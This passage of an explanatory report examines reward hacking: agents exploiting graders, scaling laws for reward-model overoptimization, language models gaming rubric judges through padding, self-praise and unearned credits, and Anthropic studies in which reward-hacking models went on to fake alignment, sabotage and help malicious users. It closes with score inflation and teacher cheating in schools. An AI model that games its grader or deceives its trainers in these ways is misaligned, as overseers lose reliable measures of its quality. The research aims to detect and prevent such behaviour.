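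A grader that improves along with the agent might stay ahead, even at similar ability, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the grader works and designs the plan to exploit it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an agent of the same ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. These figures are one researcher's hunches, but his point about plans designed to exploit the grader seems right. For example, detecting a skilled forgery can be harder than making it, even though marking an ordinary essay is easier than writing one.

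Critics reply that he imagines too weak a grader. A list of bank payments may look harmless on its own, but a grader that also sees the reasoning behind it, and perhaps the agent's whole training history, is much more likely to work out what the payments are for. The grader could also reject any plan that makes the agent much more capable without improving the grader to match. These defenses work only if honest plans still get higher ratings than every trick the agent can find, so the fourth premise is still the one critics need to refute.

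Another objection is that the argument fails to distinguish two kinds of grader. One judges results in the world, so an agent can influence it by bribing or persuading whoever gives the marks. The other judges plans inside the agent before it acts. An agent may find errors in that grader too, but they needn't lead to anything dangerous. Turner replied that he meant the second kind, and that a plan can mislead a grader just as well before the agent acts on it.

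The distinction still matters for the crudest kind of cheating, such as a student breaking into the school's computer to change her history mark. This plan is excellent if she rates plans by the mark she will end up with, but useless if she rates them by how much history she will know. An agent that applies today's standard to future results therefore has no reason to tamper with the grader, though it may still choose a plan whose results today's standard overrates.

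### Wanting the thing itself

Turner's alternative is to build an agent that cares about the thing being graded, like the boy who wants to work hard. That boy may still make mistakes, such as wasting a month on a bad textbook because it looked demanding. But he isn't looking for ways to deceive himself. If he learned the textbook was a waste of time, he would drop it, while the boy who wants approval would keep using it as long as his mother was impressed.

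The main objection is that somebody has to instil the right value, which also takes a grader. Suppose a trainer wants a system that values making diamonds but sometimes rewards it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. The system may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its ability. Critics say this is the same problem at an earlier stage.

Turner replies that the agent's values needn't be perfect, because the agent doesn't try to exploit a slightly odd value. He adds that the training grader has to be right only about what happens in training, while an approval-seeking agent keeps testing its grader for as long as it runs. Both answers make his alternative look somewhat less demanding, if anyone can reliably produce it. They don't make training safe, because training also searches for whatever scores well.

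### Four hundred answers

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write many solutions to each maths problem. A second model, the verifier, rated the solutions, and the highest-rated one became the final answer. Accuracy improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, then started to fall. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a correct solution, but it is also more likely to include a wrong one that the verifier rates higher.

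These models were small by today's standards, and Cobbe and colleagues generally used 100 candidates because that gave most of the benefit. They also found that letting the highest-rated solutions vote on the final answer partly fixed the problem. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. It presumably helps because incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly often reach different answers, while correct solutions reach the same one.

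In this experiment, one program wrote solutions and another picked the one with the highest score, and neither had a motive to get a high score. An agent's motives may affect how hard it searches and where, but picking the highest score from a long enough list can fool a grader without any motive.

### The point where true quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how the damage grows. Their graders were *reward models*, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Having people judge every answer would have taken too many labels, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

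They then optimised a language model against the small graders in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the model writes n answers and the grader picks one. In *reinforcement learning*, training repeatedly adjusts the model towards answers that score well. To measure how far either method had moved the model from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's answers are as likely as before and grows as they change. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed these formulas:

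- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much quality the search gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors eat into the gain. Both depend on the grader. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results look like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
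|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow, so stopping a little late does much less harm than not knowing there is a peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

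Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they checked it with up to 60,000. Larger graders and more training data gave better results, though graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably change the true quality it reached at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

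Gao and colleagues found that a model of 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the grader more than one of 1.2 billion. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is limited evidence against Turner's view, because they tried only two sizes and thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. They warn that their formulas may break down for models that can, which are the agents Turner worries about.

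The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to update the grader during training. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 in reinforcement learning. With one fixed grader, the gain peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, then falls to zero at a distance of 7.4. If the trainers collect fresh comparisons and replace the grader halfway to 7.4, each half contributes 1.28, for a total of 2.56. This assumes that the new grader is as good on the new answers as the old one was on the old answers, and that the two distances add up. Gao and colleagues make both assumptions but didn't test them.

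### How much search the data can support

Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, but this doesn't remove the peak in true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Longer answers are a well-known way to impress a grader, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

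Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the results depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the trainers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody has any evidence that an answer outside that set is better than average. So the most anyone can do is pick the best answer in the set. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Searching further adds no gain that the comparisons can support, so K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so a team with twice as many comparisons can usefully consider about twice as many answers.

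To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then had each grader choose from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true quality its choices reached. For the smallest grader, the √log M formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line. But plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

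The formula also gives an upper limit on what the best use of the data could achieve. It explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. Aouad and colleagues could find each peak only because they could see true quality, which a trainer using real people's preferences can't do as easily.

### Thin and heavy tails

That reasoning assumes a bell curve, and its conclusion changes if very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. In one case, the error follows the same bell curve. In the other, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², so one answer in 10,000 has an error above 100.

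| Answers to choose from | True quality of the top scorer, bell-curve errors | True quality of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0.03 |

If the grader's errors follow a bell curve, a very high score usually requires both a good answer and a lucky error, so a longer search keeps finding better answers. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error is enough to produce a very high score, and the highest-scoring answer is barely better than one picked at random.

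Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that penalising KL divergence from the original model doesn't always prevent a policy from fooling the grader. If the grader's errors have thin tails, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true quality. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn an enormous score while being no more useful than the original model.

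A model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer from the most overrated trillionth of its answers. With the heavy-tailed errors above, those answers are overrated by more than a million points, so the average score rises by more than 1,000 points. The KL divergence from the model's normal behavior is about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. With bell-curve errors, the same change would raise the average score by less than 0.01 points.

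Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of actual reward models and found that they looked thin-tailed. This finding is reassuring, though they caution that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. The finding also means that heavy tails probably don't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Thin-tailed errors unrelated to quality wouldn't explain them either, because quality would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal failure, as when a grader keeps rewarding length far beyond the lengths in its training data.

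A stricter measure of distance might help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which penalises a model much more for making extremely rare answers common. On one version of this measure, the trick with one answer in 1,000 has a distance of about 14 instead of 0.02, so even a loose limit would rule it out. The paper proves that such a limit keeps the score bounded for a class of errors that includes some with heavier tails than a bell curve, but none as heavy-tailed as those in this example.

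## What happens when AI systems are trained against written rubrics?

The reward models in those experiments score each answer with a single number, and nobody can look up what earned the points. Some developers now train models against written rubrics instead, especially in fields such as medicine, where no answer key can settle whether a long answer is good. Rubrics have the advantage that people can read and correct them, but a model may still learn to game one, as Ben did with his teacher's.

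### How a rubric becomes a reward

One step of *rubric-based reinforcement learning* goes like this:

1. The model gets a question and writes several answers to it, often 16.
2. An LLM judge, a second language model, compares each answer with a rubric for that question and marks every item as met or not met.
3. The weighted share of items in the answer's favour becomes its reward.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards likelier and the others less likely.

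Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for stating the dose, and includes a 2-point penalty item for irrelevant material. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which an answer earns a penalty item's points by avoiding the fault. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and stays on topic therefore scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the model's other three answers score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the average of all four is 0.5, so training pushes the model towards the answer that scored 0.7 and away from the one that scored 0.3.

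The judge has the rubric and the model has only the question, but the model still learns the criteria from its rewards. If answers that end with a disclaimer keep scoring above average, the model will write more disclaimers.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this learning at intervals during training. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The smaller the difference, the more the model writes as if it had read the criteria. Training narrowed the difference, at least at first. But the untrained model met more of the medical criteria with the rubric in its instructions than the trained model ever met without it.

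### Credit for items the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, without affecting the training. Researchers often call the training judge's score the *proxy* score and the stronger judge's the *gold* score. Since the answers and rubrics are identical, any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

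Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical items and 20% of science items, according to the panel's majority view. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in each field. To see what training added, the researchers checked every 25 steps which items the training judge had newly begun to credit, and counted how many of these all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | New credits rejected by the panel, science |
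|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the proxy score kept climbing after the gold score had levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrote better answers, but their share of rejected credits grew just as fast. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, it kept nearly all of its gain.

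The researchers sorted 53,447 of the wrong credits by kind. In 36% of them, the item had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the point the item required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions for both. A hurried human examiner would probably make the same mistakes.

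Stopping training early limits the damage if the trainer knows when to stop. The training judge did not help with that decision, because its score was highest at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of how much the model writes as if it had read the rubric peaked close to where the gold score did, and it needs no panel. With the weaker judge in medicine, stopping at that measure's peak lost at most 0.13% of the gold score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the training judge's peak. Both losses are small, so the measure is more useful as a warning than as a way to get a better model.

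### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied every item perfectly would reward a bad answer if the rubric omitted its flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The three panel models compared its answers with the original model's, and preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric but the original on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered relevance by 1.1, factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. It also made answers 2.8 times as long.

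This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer but not every false or irrelevant statement a bad one might contain. During training, the share of "contains" items that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoids" items they met fell from 52% to 50%.

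The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation. The judges without the rubric were also given some criteria. Their instructions told them to score conciseness, count false claims, and rate a short accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Some of their preference for the original model's shorter answers therefore came from the instructions, and another prompt might have produced a smaller gap. But a medical model that makes more false claims has become worse under any sensible instructions.

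### Adding a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody can observe true quality, and a judge may have a dozen biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise averages out, like the tired teacher's errors. Bias is the part of the score that a model can raise without writing better, including unearned credit and points for padding that the rubric fails to penalise. On this account, a model is reward hacking when the average bias in its scores rises while the true quality of its writing stays level or falls.

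To observe this, the researchers deliberately added a bias to the grading. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 if it was present. An answer that deserved 0.4 but had the feature got 0.9, beating an answer without it that deserved 0.8. The four features were certain words, good wishes to the reader, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

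| Feature | Tasks | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common. Features that were more common in good answers spread early, presumably because training on those answers also reinforced the features. Self-praise was more common in worse answers and took several hundred steps to spread. There were only six runs, and the order isn't perfect, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

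Self-praise was still harmful when it started late. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Ordinary training raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to work out from the training logs when the exploitation had begun. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and counted how often the suspected feature appeared. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined steps one at a time, missed the problem in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained exactly one strong bias, they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle several weak biases together. The "true quality" here is also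 another LLM judge's rubric score, so this set-up can't detect anything the rubric omits.

### How far to trust a gold judge

Outside such experiments, a stronger judge is usually the best check available. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Because the gold judge costs about 20 times as much, it marked answers only every 20 steps, on questions outside the training set. On HealthBench's hardest medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31%. The gold score then fell while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score dropped more than 21 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with reward models.

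Yang and colleagues don't read much into the size of the gap between the two scores, because one judge may just be stricter. If the gold judge always marked ten points too low, its whole curve would be ten points lower but would peak in the same place. The location of the peak is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap. Even this assumes that the gold judge's errors stay the same as the answers change. A gold judge biased against long answers would mark more harshly as answers grew, even if their content was improving.

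Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on about 3,200 item marks in each field. On a measure of agreement that runs to 100, the three panel members scored between 79 and 81, roughly the same as human experts score against one another. But GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than the judge whose credits it was rejecting, and some of those rejections may have been the panel's mistakes.

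GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which doesn't look much worse. But this comparison used answers from older GPT-4 models that nobody had trained to score well with the judge. Like Ben's rubric, a judge can work well on ordinary answers and badly on answers tailored to it.

### Dropping items at random

Yang and colleagues blame part of the problem on rubrics that never change. Many items are stock phrases that recur across rubrics, such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, ignores a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step. It grades all answers to a question on the same remaining items to keep the comparison fair.

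On average, dropout doesn't favour honest answers over tricks. Suppose one answer beats the others by 4 points on a single item, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four items. If every item has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about seven times in eight. Training therefore pushes more steadily towards the answer that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

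Dropping half the items slowed the decline in gold scores but did not prevent it. From step 400 to step 600, it raised the average gold score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine, while the model did about as well as before on the full training rubric. The best score hardly changed, and in science the gold score still fell by 16 points after its peak. Dropping 60% of the items was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to whichever items currently separate the answers best also did worse than leaving the rubric alone, perhaps because it puts more training pressure on items that the model is already learning to exploit.

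Rubrics also tend to repeat requirements. If three items cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried grouping items with similar wording and dropping each group together, which removes the repeated requirement half the time. In their main comparisons, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

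Nearly all of these figures come from one training run per setting. The exception is a model with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained twice on the medical questions with half the items dropped. Its gold score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 with no dropout. Since two runs of the same setting differed by about three points, a two-point gain in medicine could easily be luck, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to dismiss.

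### Rubrics for questions with no answer

Experts are expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write rubrics when the honest answer is that the question can't be answered. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion they don't support.

One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and don't give this probability. A version of Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the absence of trials as proof that the probability was zero, and gave full credit for "0.0%". An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents didn't allow any such estimate scored 36.

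The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote the answer it expected to score highest, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked this answer and an honest one. Opus 5 then checked the first answer against a list of claims that the evidence did and didn't allow. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

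On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared lists of claims never failed on these tasks, so good rubrics for them exist. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered Sonnet 5's failure rate from 67% to 49%, but the drops for the two other models tested were small enough to be due to chance.

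The failure rates depend heavily on which model checks the attacks. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics written by Opus 5 and GPT-5.5's attacks on them, and changed only the model that checked the attacks against the rubrics. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers can't say which checker is right, so the headline range of 8% to 26% may be quite inaccurate. The test also involves no training. The attacker reads the rubric, whereas a model in training has to discover the rubric's weak points by trial and error and may never find some of them.

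### Repairing the rubric first

An attacker like this can also help fix a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious flaw. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the flaw, another model rewrites the rubric. The rewrite replaces the original only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

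They tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Looking for flawed answers that got full marks was important, because accuracy was only 72.8% when the models wrote sample answers without trying to fool the rubric. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 settings.

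The answer pairs are a slightly odd test for a method meant to stop reward hacking, because nobody had trained a model to exploit these rubrics. They show that the repaired rubrics are better, and the training results are more direct evidence that the improvement matters in practice. Repair mostly addresses omissions and vague wording in rubrics. It might also reduce the judge's errors a little, because the method requires each item to check only one thing, and 36% of the wrong credits in Mahmoud's study involved items that checked several.

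### Does cheating spread to other tasks?

Two studies by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, differ on whether a model that learns to game its grader also becomes less trustworthy in general. Both mainly concern tasks with automatic graders, such as coding problems checked by test programs, where a model can sometimes pass by interfering with the check.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to coding tests. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and engaged in sabotage. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment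 in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there.

In August 2026, Richard Qi, MacDiarmid and two colleagues published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated on dozens of other graded tasks, but on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary Claude Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to "go rogue" when someone urged it to escape onto the internet. However, the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly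 visible.

This is better news than the 2025 result, but the protection looks weak because anyone who writes the prompt can claim there is a grader. The two studies also differ in their models and training tasks, so comparing them can't show why the misbehaviour spread widely in one and not the other.

Results from outside Anthropic are also mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up the 2025 study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as the title indicates, found some of the same spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no serious misalignment after training two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a wider variety of exploitable tasks. Those tasks were almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's.

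One possible explanation is that the effect of cheating depends on how the model interprets it. Astral Codex Ten points to an earlier experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general, but not if the user had asked for the code for a cybersecurity class. Similarly, a model that treats beating the grader as part of the exercise may not become malicious elsewhere. The success of inoculation prompting fits this explanation, because the prompt presents the cheating as part of the exercise.

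It is less clear how this applies to rubrics. The blog reports a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of Gao's co-authors, with the caveat that it may have misunderstood him. He suggested that a model can hack an automatic grader outright but can only flatter or manipulate a judge with a rubric, and that it may treat people as it treats that judge. If so, training against rubrics is less likely to produce a model that breaks into things, and more likely to produce one that pads its answers and praises its own work when talking to ordinary users. The exploits in this year's rubric experiments were mostly of that milder sort, but none of the experiments tested whether the habits carry over to ungraded conversations.

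## How can an evaluator check that a score still means something?

Researchers who train models against rubrics can use a stronger judge to check whether a score still tracks quality, but schools and employers usually have no such judge. They also can't rely on checks made before anyone cared about the results, so they have to check the scores while people are trying to raise them. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a handbook chapter on accountability, builds on work by Koretz and Hamilton showing that evidence collected when little is at stake can't justify using a test to hold schools to account.

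### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Evaluators can compare scores with results on a separate audit test, but often no suitable one exists. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades and isn't given every year. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes building the audit into the official test. Most questions resemble those of earlier years, while a few *audit items* test the same subject in ways that teachers have had no reason to practise. Gains that appear only on the familiar questions suggest score inflation. Because both kinds of question appear in the same test, pupils are unlikely to try hard on one kind and not the other.

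Some audit items cover parts of the subject that the test usually leaves out. Others cover the usual content but look different. For instance, questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. An audit item could give pupils a calculator and a triangle whose sides aren't all whole numbers, which they could solve with the theorem but not with the two ratios alone.

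Koretz and Béguin compare two weights for each skill to find out what needs auditing. The *effective test weight* is how much the score changes when a pupil gets slightly better at that skill (the partial derivative of the score). The *inference weight* is how much the skill matters to the conclusions people draw from the score. In the earlier example, the course was half algebra and half geometry, but the test was 80% algebra. Geometry therefore has a test weight of 0.2 and an inference weight of 0.5, so extra geometry questions would make good audit items. Eliminating wrong options has some test weight but an inference weight of zero. Real inference weights are much vaguer, and somebody has to judge them.

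The evaluator also has to decide when to introduce the audit items. If it includes them from the first year, it knows how hard they were before anyone coached students on the other questions, which makes later gaps easy to interpret. But nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, so the evaluator may choose audit items that fail to detect the inflation. If it waits a few years, it can study old papers and preparation books first, but it won't know how hard the audit items were before the coaching began.

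Losing the starting point matters because officials compare one year's test with the next by repeating some questions, called linking items, and treating better results on them as learning. Suppose 50% of pupils got these questions right in the first year and 60% do in the third, only because teachers have coached pupils on them. The evaluator adds an audit item that is just as hard as the linking items originally were, and 50% get it right. The usual calculation counts the gain on the linking items as learning, so it rates the audit item as harder than they are, and the results don't show the inflation.

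Late audit items can still reveal differences between schools. If pupils at one school do 5 points worse on the audit items than on the familiar ones, and pupils at another do 20 points worse, the difficulty of the items can't explain the difference because both schools had the same ones. Evaluators can also give both kinds of question to pupils in a place that doesn't use the official test. But schools there have little reason to take part, they may teach a different curriculum, and their pupils may skip the harder written questions, which would make the audit items look too difficult and hide some of the inflation.

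*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials, which used New York State's maths tests. Scores on these tests were already known to be inflated. In the first three years of the testing programme, the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over a slightly longer period, and state officials publicly called the results misleading.

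All three trials had weaknesses. In the first, the researchers put audit items into a separate trial test, which few pupils took and some may not have taken seriously. In the second, they used the official test but could give each pupil only four audit items. In the third, they used questions on standards that the state had just begun to test, so they had many more pupils but could not control the questions.

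Most of the audit items had been added too late to measure total inflation, so the researchers looked at which pupils had the largest gaps. They expected larger gaps among pupils who had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before, because teachers have the most reason to coach them. Many comparisons showed this pattern, or larger gaps in schools with more poor pupils, but a number showed neither. Some misses are unsurprising with so few audit items per pupil. The trials suggest that built-in audits can detect severe inflation, but finding no inflation with four questions does not prove that scores are sound.

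### Traces of altered answers

Teachers who change their pupils' answers leave a different kind of evidence. In Chicago, school staff cleaned the answer sheets after the Iowa test by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which also gave them a chance to change answers. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for signs of tampering in seven years of answers from third- to seventh-graders.

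One sign is a jump in scores that disappears the next year, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class's gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next gets 1.81. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.5, which gives 1.15.

The other sign is an odd pattern in the answers. The researchers measured how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers was, how similar pupils' answers were overall, and whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions. They also checked whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right. Fifteen weak pupils who all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest, look much more suspicious than ten strong pupils who get the first five right.

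Either sign can have an innocent cause. A good teacher may be followed by a poor one, and pupils who had the same lessons may make the same mistakes. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted how often the signs appeared together. The two signs were only weakly related in ordinary classrooms, so by chance about two or three classrooms in 1,000 should be in the top 5% on both. On a typical subject test, there were about 11 more per 1,000 than expected, and Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating. Depending on the cut-off, they estimate that someone cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year.

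The excess disappeared when the researchers shuffled pupils into imaginary classrooms, as it should if teachers had caused it. The researchers also retested some classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while the others kept their gains. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, six teachers lost their jobs and three principals received reprimands.

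The statistical model gave good evidence that cheating was common, but the newspaper went too far in saying that it had "conclusively proved" widespread cheating. The evidence against any one teacher was much weaker. Of every 13 or 14 classrooms in the top 5% on both signs, two or three would be there by chance, so a retest is a fairer basis for an accusation.

The method also misses a lot. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets themselves to see how often they would catch the changes:

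| Answers changed per pupil | Share of the class | Caught if the changes form one block | Caught if they are scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 50% | under 60% | 34% |
| 6 | 100% | very likely | almost always |

Test scores vary so much from year to year that a few extra correct answers often don't produce an unusual jump, especially in a class that would otherwise have done badly. The method is also unlikely to catch a teacher who gives pupils extra time, and it isn't designed to find coaching. So the true rate of cheating was probably higher than the estimates.

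The signs of gaming to look for depend on the test. Chicago later used an untimed test for high-stakes decisions, and CPS OIG, the school system's inspector general, recommended shorter sessions and fewer pauses. It also wanted schools to record who supervised each test, so that auditors could look for unusual results by supervisor. In New York, the sign was a shortage of scores just below the pass mark. Dee and colleagues found that teachers were more likely to help a high-achieving pupil in that range than a low-achieving one, though more low-achieving pupils benefited because more of them scored near the mark.

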